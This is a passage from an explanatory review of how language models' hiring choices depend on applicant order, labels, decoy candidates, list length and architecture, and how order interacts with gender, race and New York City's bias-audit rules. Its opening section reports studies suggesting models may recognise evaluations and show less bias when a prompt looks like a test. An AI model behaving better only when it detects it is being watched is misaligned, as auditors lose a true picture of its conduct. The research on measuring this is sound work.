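The multiple-choice answers are not good evidence of recognition. The models chose "fairness test" for 74% of the lists in the bottom row, which had no racial contrast. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it for 96% of single applications, although the unprompted answers almost never described a single application that way. Offering the option evidently suggested the answer. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether models can recognise evaluations, notes that such questions are informative only if they don't prime the model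 and it answers honestly. A question asked afterwards also cannot show that recognition influenced the original ranking.

Other studies do show that models can behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (Gao and Kreiss, 2025) found that prompts resembling an evaluation changed how much gender bias models showed. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models accept or reject one résumé at a time. The models showed very little bias when given simple prompts that warned against it. When the researchers added details such as a real company's description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, in favour of Black and female applicants.

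Those results fit the idea that models behave better in obvious tests, but the added details also changed the task. A stricter standard, for example, changes which applicants are close to the threshold, where a slight preference has the most influence.

The evidence does not settle which explanation is right for race, but the first is better supported for order. Near-identical résumés look like a test whether or not ties are allowed, yet Chen and Xiao's models showed strong primacy as soon as they had to choose. A lack of any better reason to choose explains both the ties and the primacy, whereas recognizing a test might explain only the ties.

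A clearer test would use equally qualified applicants whose résumés differ as much as real ones do, in a prompt that does not look like an experiment. The reworded résumés that Castleman and colleagues used partly meet these conditions. Under the original prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 declared ties in 98% to 99% of the software engineer pairs, even though the wording differed. But those résumés contained names or awards that signalled race and gender, so the models could still have recognised an audit.

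### An employer with one vacancy

An employer with one vacancy still has to choose, and Castleman and colleagues point out that many real systems do not let the model abstain. In those systems, the model's forced choice determines who gets the interview, even if that choice is arbitrary.

Ties can also hide differences that an employer would want to know. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, distinguish a tie between equivalent options, a tie where people are also unsure, and a tie that hides a real difference in quality. They had three models compare answers to questions under increasingly strict instructions to ignore citations and other aspects of presentation. The strictest instructions also required a tie when two answers were equally correct. When only one answer was correct, the models still chose it at least 93% of the time. But under the stricter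 instructions they also declared ties between answers of moderately different quality, in a set where two human judges had agreed on the better answer in 91 of 100 pairs.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) illustrates how much information ties can hide. When a model scored chatbot answers separately, 59.8% of the pairs in one test had equal scores. When it compared the same answers directly, only 3.9% of the pairs tied. The direct comparisons picked the better answer 66.3% of the time even when the difference in quality was small. If the same is true of close finalists for a job, a forced choice between them could partly reflect merit as well as order.

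If the model declares a tie, a recruiter or the software has to break it. Many sorting routines leave tied items in their original order, so a program that sorts applicants by the model's ranking and picks the top one would break every tie in favor of the applicant listed first, even if the model itself had no order effect.

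## What produces the effect: place, label, list length and model design

The slight preference for Candidate A in Rozado's audit suggests that the letter labels affect the choice, but it doesn't show how much they matter compared with place. To measure this, some prompts would need to list Candidate B before Candidate A.

### Place and label in a crossed design

Brucks and Toubia (2025) varied place and label independently in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, though not with job applicants. In each prompt, they listed three sets of items, such as three sets of five countries, and asked how the other two compared with the first.

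The prompts differed in five ways. The labels were letters (A, B, C) or symbols (#, %, *). The two answer sets could come in either order, and so could their labels. GPT-4 had to pick either the set closer to the first or the one farther from it, and only some prompts required it to explain its answer. That makes 2⁵ = 32 prompts for each trio of sets. With 180 trios, GPT-4 received 5,760 prompts at temperature 0 and gave 5,447 usable answers.

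GPT-4 chose the first-listed option 63.2% of the time, and it chose B over C 74.3% of the time. (The paper also gives 63.2% for B in one place, but its more detailed results fit 74.3%.) The balance between place and label depended on the kind of label:

| Labels | First-listed option wins | Favoured label wins | Favoured label wins when first | Favoured label wins when second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
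| Letters | 53.6% | 74.3% (B) | 78% | 71% |
| Symbols | 73.4% | 54.2% (the percent sign) | 78% | 31% |

The last two columns are calculated from the other figures in the same way as for a stronger and a weaker applicant, with the favoured label treated as the stronger applicant. They are approximate because GPT-4 failed to answer some prompts.

An auditor who always put the favoured label first would have seen the applicant with that label win 78% of the time in both rows. Most of that advantage came from the label when the labels were letters, since B still won 71% of the time from second place, and from the place when they were symbols.

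Brucks and Toubia suggest that GPT-4 relied more on order when the labels were a weaker cue. Llama 3.1 did not follow this pattern. It chose B 76.7% of the time and the percent sign equally often, so an unusual label is not necessarily neutral. When the percent sign came first and the question asked for the closer set, Llama 3.1 chose that label 99.4% of the time.

The wording of the question also mattered. GPT-4 chose the first-listed option 70.4% of the time when asked for the closer set and 56.4% when asked for the farther one. The first-listed option appeared right next to the set it was compared with, which may have made it seem more similar. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the share would then have dropped below 50% when the question asked for the farther set.

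A hiring prompt has a similar layout when the job description comes just before the first résumé. Part of the order effect could then depend on how far each résumé is from the job description. Moving the description to the end of the prompt would test this.

Columbia Business School's press release *No Matter the Question, ChatGPT wants to be First* (2025) illustrates the findings with a recruiter who is told that "Candidate A" is better qualified. The study did not test this scenario. Its models compared sets of items, and in the lettered prompts A was the label of the reference set, so it was never a possible answer.

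### Telling the model that the order is random

If people tend to list better options first, a model trained on their writing might treat order as a clue to quality. Telling the model that the order is random should weaken the effect. Brucks and Toubia tested this with GPT-4 in a second experiment of 64,800 prompts, using single words instead of sets. A third of the prompts ended with the statement "I have randomized the order and labels of these two items," a third included a statement that the user had chosen the order and labels, and the rest had no such statement.

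The statements made almost no difference. GPT-4 chose the first-listed word 63.8% of the time when told the order was random and 65.0% when told the user had set it. Llama 3.1 instead favoured the second word with both statements.

The GPT-4 result counts against the idea that the model uses order as a clue but doesn't rule it out, since a model can fail to act on information it was given. The Llama result is also a reason for caution about warnings like the one in Castleman and colleagues' hiring prompts, because a sentence meant to remove primacy can produce recency.

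### Place and label in newer models

Place also matters apart from the label in tests of models newer than GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. *DiSCo* (2026), a study of cultural preferences, gave six models four lettered options and a fact about each, and rotated the facts and the options separately. Without an order effect, the models would choose the option whose fact came first 25% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose it 27.8% of the time, GPT-5.4 Nano 42.2%, and the other four models between 29% and 35%. This setup is closer to a hiring prompt, in which the text about each applicant is much longer than the label.

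*When the Judge Acts* (2026) had a Qwen model choose between images. When every image appeared once in each of four places, the model picked the image shown first 52.5% of the time. It still favored the first place when two-character codes replaced the letter labels.

These results contrast with those for L3TR, the system for matching résumés to jobs, whose apparent primacy came mostly from the letter "A". Whether place or label matters more seems to depend on the model and the prompt, so an auditor has to vary both. The prompt's wording can also change the size of the effect without changing its direction. In *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026), Gemma 4 showed primacy under every wording with reported results, but the strongest effect was about five times the weakest.

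### An inferior third applicant

The choice between two applicants can also depend on who else is on the list. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, tested this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the role of a recruiter. The applicants for a nursing job, for example, had these qualifications:

| Applicant | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
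|---|---|---|
| Target | 3 years | 6 years |
| Competitor | 6 years | 3 years |
| Decoy | 2 years | 5 years |

The prompt said that both kinds of experience were equally important, so the target and the competitor should be about equally attractive. The decoy is worse than the target in both respects but better than the competitor on patient care. A consistent recruiter would never choose the decoy and would choose between the other two as if it were not there. But people often choose the target more when such a decoy is present, which psychologists call the attraction effect.

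Valkanova and Yordanov used six jobs and averaged the results over all six orders of the three applicants. They could read GPT-3.5's answer probabilities directly, but for GPT-4 they sampled 100 answers in each order at temperature 1. Adding the decoy raised the target's chances in all six jobs with GPT-3.5 and in five of six with GPT-4, though the average effect was larger with GPT-4. The exception was the mechanical engineer job, where the target still gained when the decoy had the same degree.

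Order also had a strong influence. Often, GPT-4 chose the target almost every time in one order and almost never in another. When the nursing candidates were listed with the decoy first, the competitor second and the target last, GPT-4 almost always chose the target, though it almost never did so without the decoy.

The decoy's qualifications may not be the only cause of this reversal, because adding someone at the top of the list also moves the other applicants down and changes their letters. Averaging over all the orders evens out such effects, but the study cannot separate the effect of place from that of the label, because the first applicant was always A.

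The significance tests for GPT-4 probably overstate the strength of the evidence. They treat the 600 answers in each condition as independent, but those answers come from six orders repeated 100 times each, and the repetitions add little when GPT-4 nearly always gives the same answer for a given order. If it switches from never choosing the target to always choosing it in just one order, the target's average share rises by 17 points. The stronger evidence is that the effect recurred across jobs and many different decoys.

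A detailed warning about decoys, with an example and advice on avoiding the bias, did not significantly reduce the average effect in either model. With GPT-4, the warning reduced the bias for some jobs and slightly increased it for others. Valkanova and Yordanov note that an applicant's old CV could act as a decoy for the new one, and that applicants could exploit the effect by submitting a second, weaker CV under another name. Their applicant descriptions contained little more than two qualifications each, so the effect could be weaker with full CVs.

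### Lists of up to 160 options

Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, measured the effect of list length using lists of 5 to 160 options, each with exactly one correct answer. The tasks included finding the document that answers a question, choosing a diagnosis and classifying scientific papers, but none involved hiring.

As the lists grew from 5 to 160 options, accuracy on 1,000 document questions fell from 88.0% to 28.7% for Phi-4-mini, from 95.3% to 62.2% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 99.3% to 91.2% for Qwen3-30B. GPT-5.4 did better than the small models on the diagnosis task, but its accuracy still fell from 98.5% with 5 options to 77.5% with 160 and 49.0% with 640.

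The open models' answers also shifted towards the top, although the correct answers were spread evenly through the list. With 160 diagnoses, an unbiased model would pick from the first 32 about 20% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B did so 81% of the time, Phi-4-mini 69% and Qwen3-30B 46%.

The options had numbers, so a preference for low numbers could have looked like primacy. In the reversed-index control, Lin and colleagues gave the highest numbers to the first options and the lowest to the last. The models still favoured the top of the list, so place was the main cause.

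Prompt length explains only part of the drop in accuracy. Adding up to 7,520 tokens (words or parts of words) of irrelevant text changed average accuracy by at most 6.5 points in either direction. The difficulty seems to come more from comparing many options. When Lin and colleagues inserted the correct answer further down the list, it was less likely to replace the wrong answer that the model had favoured without it.

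An employer who pastes 160 résumés into one prompt might see a similar effect, but in hiring, several applicants may be suitable and there is no answer key. The direction of the effect could also differ, since Roy and colleagues found an advantage for the last of four résumés. No study has tested the same models on lists ranging from four applicants to a hundred.

### Attention that runs only backwards

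Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text in layers. In each layer, a step called attention lets tokens take in information from other tokens. In most language models, a restriction called the causal mask prevents tokens from taking in information from later ones. The model therefore processes the first résumé without information from the second, but can use the first when it processes the second. When it writes its answer, it can draw on both.

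Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that this restriction favours early text. A text of three tokens illustrates why. Suppose each token takes in equal amounts from itself and every earlier token. After one layer, the last token contains a third of each. At the second layer it again draws equally on all three, but the middle token is now already half made up of the first. The first token's share of the last one becomes

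1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 61%.

Real transformers also have residual connections, which let each token keep part of its previous content. The table shows how much of the last token's content comes from the first, middle and last tokens, without a residual connection and with one at half the total weight.

| Layers | Attention only | With residual connection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% / 33% / 33% | 17% / 17% / 67% |
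| 2 | 61% / 28% / 11% | 32% / 24% / 44% |
| 3 | 79% / 18% / 4% | 45% / 25% / 30% |

Attention alone makes the first token increasingly dominant. With the residual connection, early and late tokens have more influence than middle ones. Researchers have found a similar U-shaped pattern in real models, which often use information less well when it is in the middle of a long text.

Position encodings, which represent where tokens are relative to one another, usually give nearby tokens more weight. This favours recent text and partly offsets the effect of the causal mask.

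In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) combined all three influences and compared the resulting predictions with the measured influence of each token in 30 combinations of models and datasets. The average discrepancy was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for the theory based on attention alone.

This is good evidence about which parts of a text influence a model, but influence is not the same as preference. A weak résumé might be more likely to lose if it has more influence. That would fit Yin and colleagues' finding of primacy among strong résumés and recency among weak ones, but the connection is a conjecture that nobody appears to have tested on résumés.

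Lin and colleagues also found that attention alone did not explain the models' choices. On lists of 80 options, Llama 3.1 8B spread its attention fairly evenly and Phi-4-mini gave more to the later options, yet both chose mostly from the top of the list. This doesn't refute the theory, because attention at individual layers is a cruder measure than the accumulated influence in the theory.

### What interventions have shown

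Changing part of a model and observing the result gives stronger evidence of causes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, point out that order can affect a transformer's calculations only through the causal mask and the position encodings. They changed how models apply both and proved that the output must then stay the same whatever order a user lists documents or answers in. This establishes that the order effect needs at least one of these components. It does not explain why one model favours the first applicant and another the last when both models have the same two components.

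Wu and colleagues trained small networks to find a matching item in a list of eight. Even when the match was equally likely to be in any place during training, the networks favoured the start of the list, more strongly when they had more layers. When matches were more common in the first and last places, networks with position encodings learned to favour both ends. A network's design can therefore produce an order effect by itself, and its training data can change that effect.

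In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trained versions of GPT-2 and Llama from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. Models that had to recall the whole list, in any order, tended to start with the first words. Models that had to recall only the last few words recalled the end of the list best, and GPT-2 models trained on both tasks recalled the beginning and end best.

The researchers then disrupted "attention sinks", the early tokens that attract a large share of attention despite carrying little meaning. This removed the primacy effect and made the models worse at recalling the whole list, but it did not affect recall of the last few words. They also trained T5, whose encoder attends in both directions, and found no primacy effect. This suggests that the causal mask matters, but it is less conclusive because T5 also differs from the other models in other ways.

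Place and label also seem to be separate inside a model. In *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of studying how language models work internally, researchers altered internal activity while models answered multiple-choice questions. At many layers, they could separately change the place the model had identified as correct and the letter it would give as its answer. This fits the finding that order and label effects can vary independently, although the test concerned correct answers, not a preference for a place.

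These experiments are evidence that the causal mask and position encodings cause order effects in general, but none of them measured how an intervention changed a model's choice between job applicants.

### Model size, reasoning and training

Design features that almost all models share cannot explain why models favour different positions. In multiple-choice tests reported in *SCOPE* (2025), the ChatGPT and Llama models and Gemini 1.5 Flash tended to favour the first of four options, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to favour the last. With five options, GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured the later ones instead.

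Larger models and those that reason before answering often show smaller order effects on questions with a correct answer. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on about 14,000 four-option exam questions. They put the correct answer in the same place for every question, then repeated the test for each of the other three places. The table shows the gap in accuracy between the best and worst places, in percentage points.

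| Model | Immediate answer | "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Li and colleagues' conclusion that models with extended reasoning are "nearly immune" to order effects is too broad for hiring. Order has little influence when a model can identify the right answer, but a model comparing two similar applicants may have no clear reason to prefer one. Roy and colleagues found a large order effect in DeepSeek-V4-Pro when it compared résumés, and most of the reasoning models in Rozado's audit showed primacy. Even on exam questions, the effect can return in another language. GPT-5.2 showed a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese with step-by-step reasoning.

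Training is the other likely source of differences between models. Developers first train a model to predict text, then train it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) compares models before and after instruction training. All of them favoured the first answer, but the effect was smaller after instruction training, so that training did not create the effect in these models.

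Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, swapped the instruction data of two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring and framing. The pattern of biases depended more on the original model than on the instruction data. The two original models differed in both design and training text, so the comparison doesn't show that the text was the cause. The study also did not focus on order effects.

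Human ratings could still contribute, because developers use them to train reward models, which score a language model's answers during later training. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds order effects in reward models too and warns that language models could pick them up in later training, but it does not measure whether this happens. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), a model trained to compare texts initially favoured the second text, but during reinforcement learning it moved close to choosing each position 50% of the time. Later training can therefore change an order effect substantially, whatever its original source.

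### Comparison with human recruiters

People also show order effects, and one explanation is that models learned them from human writing. *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models* (2025) contrasts this with the view that the task of predicting text itself makes early words important. The study examines primacy in artificial networks that cannot have inherited human bias. Salvatore and colleagues' experiments with random lists also produced primacy, without any human sentences to copy. Human writing is therefore not necessary for an order effect, although it may strengthen or redirect one.

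The human hiring studies that Valkanova and Yordanov review are about decoys. They credit Scott Highhouse with first demonstrating the decoy effect, in 1996, by having participants choose among three job candidates described by their interview behaviour and past performance. Jerel Slaughter and colleagues found the effect again in 1999 when participants watched videos of the candidates instead of reading numbers. In 2020, Steffen Keck and Wenjie Tang found that male decoys helped male candidates more than female ones. The pattern was somewhat similar in GPT-3.5, where a decoy helped the target candidate mainly when the two had the same gender, but GPT-4 showed no such difference on average.

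These studies show that an irrelevant applicant can sway people as well as models, but they don't show whether the order of two résumés sways people. Carney and Banaji's finding that people prefer whatever they meet first is more relevant to order, but they did not test recruiters reading résumés. None of the hiring audits discussed so far gave recruiters the same résumés in both orders, so their results can't be compared directly with the models' order effects.

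The likely causes also differ. A recruiter may forget details of the first résumé while reading the second, whereas a model has the full text of both when it answers. Salvatore and colleagues argue, however, that people and models both adapt to tasks that require remembering either a whole list or only its latest items. That is plausible for recall, but choosing the better of two applicants is a different task.

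The order effect in models resembles the one in people, but it seems more likely to be a separate effect than an inherited one. It can arise from a network's design without human text, and it can reverse when the model is told that the order is random. The case is weaker for the effect's exact direction and size in hiring, because human writing and ratings may well influence both. Even a close resemblance would not prove that models inherited the effect from people. Valkanova and Yordanov note that biologists have found the attraction effect in frogs and amoeba-like organisms, which cannot have learned it from human writing.

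## How order combines with gender and race

In Rozado's hiring audit, the models chose the first-listed applicant in 63.5% of the choices and the woman in 56.9% of the same choices. Every pair had one woman and one man, so the two advantages sometimes favored the same applicant and sometimes different ones. Rozado left the interaction between them to future research, but his two totals are enough to work out how often women and men won when listed first and when listed second.

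### The table behind the totals

Let a be the share of pairs that the woman wins when she comes first, and b the share that the man wins when he comes first. Women and men came first equally often, because Rozado swapped the names within each pair. The first-listed share p is therefore the average of a and b. A woman in second place wins whenever the man ahead of her loses, which happens 1 − b of the time, so the women's share g is the average of a and 1 − b:

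p = (a + b)/2

g = (a + 1 − b)/2

Adding the equations gives a = p + g − 1/2, and subtracting the second from the first gives b = p − g + 1/2. In the hiring audit, a is 0.635 + 0.569 − 0.5, or 70.4%, and b is 0.635 − 0.569 + 0.5, or 56.6%.

The same calculation works for Rozado's follow-up on promotions, loans and other favourable decisions, where the first-listed person won 57.2% of the time and women won 56.4%. (His report describes the remaining 42.8% as the share of "male candidates", evidently a slip for those listed second.)

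| | Hiring audit | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Woman first: woman wins | 70.4% | 63.6% |
| Woman first: man wins | 29.6% | 36.4% |
| Man first: man wins | 56.6% | 50.8% |
| Man first: woman wins | 43.4% | 49.2% |

The result barely depends on the assumption that women and men came first equally often. The hiring audit lost 110 of its 30,800 answers, and even if all 110 came from prompts that listed the man first, the figures would change by less than a tenth of a point.

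In the hiring audit, a man listed first still beat the woman listed second more often than not. In the follow-up, the effects of order and gender were almost the same size, so listing the man first did little more than cancel the models' preference for women. These results are averages over 22 models in the audit and 20 in the follow-up. Some models would show quite different results, such as the one that favoured the second-listed applicant in the hiring audit.

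### What mixed pairs cannot show

According to the table, a woman's chance of winning in the hiring audit fell from 70.4% when she appeared first to 43.4% when she appeared second. A man's fell from 56.6% to 29.6%. Both drops are 27 points, but this isn't evidence that order affects women and men equally. The drops have to match because every win for a woman in a mixed pair is a loss for a man. Each drop equals the sum of the two win rates for appearing first, minus 100 points (70.4 + 56.6 − 100 = 27).

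At least two explanations fit the table, and they are easier to compare if the results are written as odds. The odds of winning were 2.38 to 1 for a woman listed first and 1.30 to 1 for a man listed first.

The model might prefer women and give everyone the same advantage for coming first. If coming first multiplies an applicant's odds by k, and being a woman multiplies them by m, then km = 2.38 and k/m = 1.30, so k = 1.76 and m = 1.35. Alternatively, the model might have no preference between women and men but give women a bigger advantage for coming first, multiplying a woman's odds by 2.38 and a man's by 1.30.

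The two explanations differ only in what they predict for pairs of the same gender:

| First-listed applicant wins | Same advantage, women preferred | Unequal advantage, no preference |
|---|---|---|
| Woman first, man second | 70.4% | 70.4% |
| Man first, woman second | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| Two women | 63.8% | 70.4% |
| Two men | 63.8% | 56.6% |

Rozado's audits contained no pairs of two women or two men, so they cannot separate these explanations. Adding same-gender pairs would help, unlike repeating the same comparisons.

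### Same-gender and mixed pairs compared

Besides the 768 same-gender comparisons per model, Yin and colleagues ran 1,024 mixed-gender comparisons at each temperature. These used the same résumés and paired each of four women's names with each of four men's names.

Because the favoured place changed with the quality of the résumés, Yin and colleagues took whichever place had won more same-gender pairs in each tier and counted how often that place won. At temperature 1, the favoured place won this often:

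| Model | Same-gender pairs | Mixed pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.6% | 92.8% | 0.8 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87.6% | 84.3% | 3.3 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 89.2% | 86.5% | 2.7 points |

The figure of 72.3% that the paper's main text gives for Llama 3 8B in mixed pairs is almost certainly a mistake. The appendix gives 86.5%, which is also the average of the results for the four tiers. They average to 72.3% only if second place is counted as the favoured position in the Good tier, where first place won 83% of the same-gender pairs. A figure of 72.3% would make the gap 17 points and suggest that gender often overrode order in that model.

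The mistake also affects the paper's comparison of effect sizes. Measured as Cohen's h against 50%, the order effect was 1.03 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.76 for Claude 3 Haiku, while the gender effects were 0.11 and 0.18. For Llama 3 8B, the paper reports 0.46 for order and 0.22 for gender, but the corrected share gives about 0.82 for order. The correction therefore strengthens the paper's conclusion that order outweighed gender in all three models.

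The remaining gaps are small. If every choice is treated as independent, only Claude 3 Haiku's gap is statistically significant, and barely so.

### How gender changed the result within each tier

The totals combine results that vary a good deal. The next table shows how often the first-listed applicant won at temperature 1, depending on who was listed first.

| Model and tier | Same-gender pairs | Woman first, man second | Man first, woman second |
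|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Best | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Good | 23% | 41% | 6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mediocre | 3% | 9% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Weak | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Best | 63% | 76% | 34% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Good | 11% | 30% | 3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Mediocre | 1% | 2% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Weak | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B, Best | 82% | 94% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B, Good | 83% | 96% | 61% |
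| Llama 3 8B, Mediocre | 8% | 29% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B, Weak | 0% | 2% | 0% |

Gender made a large difference where the order effect was moderate and almost none where it was nearly total. Llama 3 8B chose women in 68% of mixed pairs in the Good tier but in only 51% in the Weak tier. It may have preferred women just as much in the Weak tier, but it chose the second-listed applicant there nearly every time, and women were listed second in half the pairs. An auditor who tested only weak résumés would have reported that the model treated women and men alike, even after counterbalancing the order.

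A ceiling also helps to explain why applicants in the favoured place won slightly less often in mixed pairs. In Llama 3 8B's Good tier, the first-listed applicant won 83% of same-gender pairs. The model's preference for women could therefore add at most 17 points when a woman was listed first, but could subtract far more when a man was. It added 13 points for women and subtracted 22 for men, which brought the average down to 78.5%. The order effect did not shrink when measured in odds, and was 4.9 to 1 in same-gender pairs and 6.2 to 1 in mixed ones, by the same calculation that gave k above.

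Gender clearly outweighed order only in Claude 3 Haiku's Best tier. A woman listed second beat the man listed first about two times in three, even though the applicant listed first won 63% of same-gender pairs. The order effect was weaker in mixed-gender pairs even when measured in odds (1.3 to 1, compared with 1.7 to 1), but there were so few comparisons that this difference could be chance.

Women accounted for 89% of wins from the unfavoured position with GPT-4o-mini, 78% with Claude 3 Haiku and 90% with Llama 3 8B.

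Some of this may reflect particular names. Yin and colleagues used only eight, and the four men included Andrew Harris, whom Claude 3 Haiku rarely chose even over other men. They did not try to separate the effect of individual names from that of gender. Rozado's figures are less vulnerable to this problem because he used 110 first names for each gender. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (October 2026) supports the general direction of these results. It reports that all the models it covers leaned towards names associated with women, though its tests were deliberately artificial and the strength of the preference varied from model to model.

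Yin and colleagues combine the results for pairs of women and pairs of men. They found that the order effect was about as strong in these same-gender pairs as in mixed ones, but they do not report whether it was stronger between two women than between two men. Choosing between the two explanations of Rozado's table requires that comparison.

### Race

The algebra for gender also applies to two racial groups, as long as each comes first equally often. If the model has no preference between them, g is 50% and a and b both equal p, so the first-listed applicant has the same advantage whichever group she belongs to. The results of Rozado's follow-up were close to this when only names signalled ethnicity, as were Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings.

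Some audits find larger effects. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, where languages, activities and hobbies hinted at the applicant's background, ethnicity mattered more than gender. Résumés associated with Indian applicants ranked last in the direct comparisons. Men's résumés ranked higher than women's among Chinese and Caucasian applicants but lower among Indian and Malay applicants. Averaging over all four groups would partly cancel these gender differences, so a table of gender and order alone could hide them.

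Nobody appears to have compared the order effect in same-race and mixed-race pairs as Yin and colleagues did for gender.

### When the listing order is not random

Even a model with no preference between groups can favour one of them if the employer's list does. Suppose members of one group come first in a share w of the mixed pairs. They win p of those pairs and 1 − p of the rest, so their overall share is

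wp + (1 − w)(1 − p) = 1/2 + (2w − 1)(2p − 1)/2.

The second term is half the product of two imbalances, one in the list and one in the model. If either is zero, the groups win equally often. With the 63.5% first-listed share from Rozado's hiring audit, the results are:

| Group comes first in | Its share of wins | Other group's share | Selection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of mixed pairs | 50.0% | 50.0% | 1.00 |
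| 60% | 52.7% | 47.3% | 0.90 |
| 70% | 55.4% | 44.6% | 0.81 |
| 80% | 58.1% | 41.9% | 0.72 |
| 90% | 60.8% | 39.2% | 0.64 |
| 100% | 63.5% | 36.5% | 0.57 |

The selection ratio, the smaller share divided by the larger, falls below the usual warning level of 0.8 once one group appears first in about 71% of the mixed pairs.

These ratios cover only mixed pairs. When both applicants belong to the same group, someone from that group gets the job in either order. If an employer paired applicants from two equally large groups at random, about half the pairs would be mixed, and the ratio of 0.81 would rise to 0.90 over all pairs.

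Sorting applicants by surname can create such an imbalance. It would probably have little effect on where women and men appear in the list, because they mostly share the same surnames, but it could affect where racial groups appear. The common Chinese surnames Wang, Wu, Yang and Zhang are near the end of the alphabet, although Chen is near the beginning. Sorting by first name could affect both gender and race. Sorting by date of application would favour any group that tended to hear about the vacancy sooner.

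An earlier score could have the same effect. Some hiring tools rank applicants by how well their cover letters match the job description, and an employer might then paste the top of that ranking into a language model. If the first tool scored one group lower, its members would tend to come later in the prompt, and the order effect would penalise them a second time. Even if the first score measured merit accurately, the model would count merit twice, through the résumé and through the applicant's place in the list.

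To produce the 70% in the example, the first tool's average scores for the two groups would have to differ by a large amount, about 0.74 standard deviations if both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width. A gap of 0.2 would put the higher-scoring group first in 56% of mixed pairs and give it about 51.5% of the wins, assuming the résumés were otherwise equal. If the model in the second stage favoured the résumé it read last instead of the one it read first, that stage would work against the group that the first tool favoured.

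An imbalanced list can also conceal a preference. In Rozado's hiring audit, the models favoured both women and whoever came first. The share of women chosen would have been 43.4% plus 27 percentage points times the share of pairs in which the woman came first. If the woman had come first in only 24% of pairs, women and men would have been chosen equally often, and an employer looking at the results would have seen no sign of the preference for women.

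### The impact ratio in New York City

New York City's rules on hiring software use a ratio of this kind. *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The law covers tools whose score, ranking or recommendation substantially assists or replaces a human decision. A chatbot that chooses between two applicants would seem to qualify if the recruiter gave its choice more weight than any other factor.

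The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of the group's applicants who move forward. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. In the city's worked example, 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women are selected, which gives rates of 48% and 47% and an impact ratio of 0.979 for women. If a tool gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

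The auditor has to do this for sex, race and ethnicity, and the combinations of the two. The combinations can reveal gaps that don't appear in the broader categories, but some of the groups are tiny. The lowest ratio in the city's example is 0.789, for Native American women. Seven of the 17 are selected, and one more selection would raise the ratio to 0.90.

The impact ratio cannot detect an order effect when applicants are listed in random order, because the effect helps members of each group as often as it hurts them. Even a model that ignored the résumés and always chose the first-listed applicant would choose women and men equally often, giving an impact ratio of 1.00.

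The impact ratio also misses less extreme order effects. In Rozado's hiring audit, men's impact ratio would be 43.1/56.9, or 0.76, which reflects the preference for women but not the larger preference for the first-listed applicant. A strong order effect can even make the ratio look better. Among Llama 3 8B's mixed pairs, men's ratio was about 0.47 in the Good tier and 0.96 in the Weak tier, where the order of the applicants determined almost every choice.

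When the order is not random, the ratio can show a gap but not its cause. A ratio of 0.81 could come from how the model rates a group or from a list sorted by surname. To tell which, the auditor would need to know the order in which the model received the applicants, and the rule does not require this information.

The data auditors use makes the problem worse. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), they must use records of real decisions unless there are too few for a statistically significant audit. Such records normally contain each decision once, with the applicants in one order. Test data, which the city allows as a fallback, could include every pair in both orders, but the city has set no requirements for it. Auditors may add a check for order effects because the prescribed calculations are only a minimum.

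The city does not require employers to stop using a tool because of a low ratio, but other laws against discrimination still apply. As of August 2026, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page still directed employers to the original law and rule. The National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes a December 2025 audit in which the New York State Comptroller found significant gaps in enforcement.

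Since January 2026, Illinois civil rights law has prohibited employers from using AI in a way that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. This could plausibly cover the use of a model that treats all groups alike but reads applicants from a list in which one group usually comes first. It would not help an applicant who lost only because a random order put her second.

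## What the models' written reasons cite

An applicant who loses because she was listed second is unlikely to learn this from the model's explanation, which will probably compare qualifications. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it gives the factors that determined the choice. Faithfulness is usually hard to check, but it is easier with order effects because an auditor can reverse the order of the applicants and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged.

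### One pair, two winners

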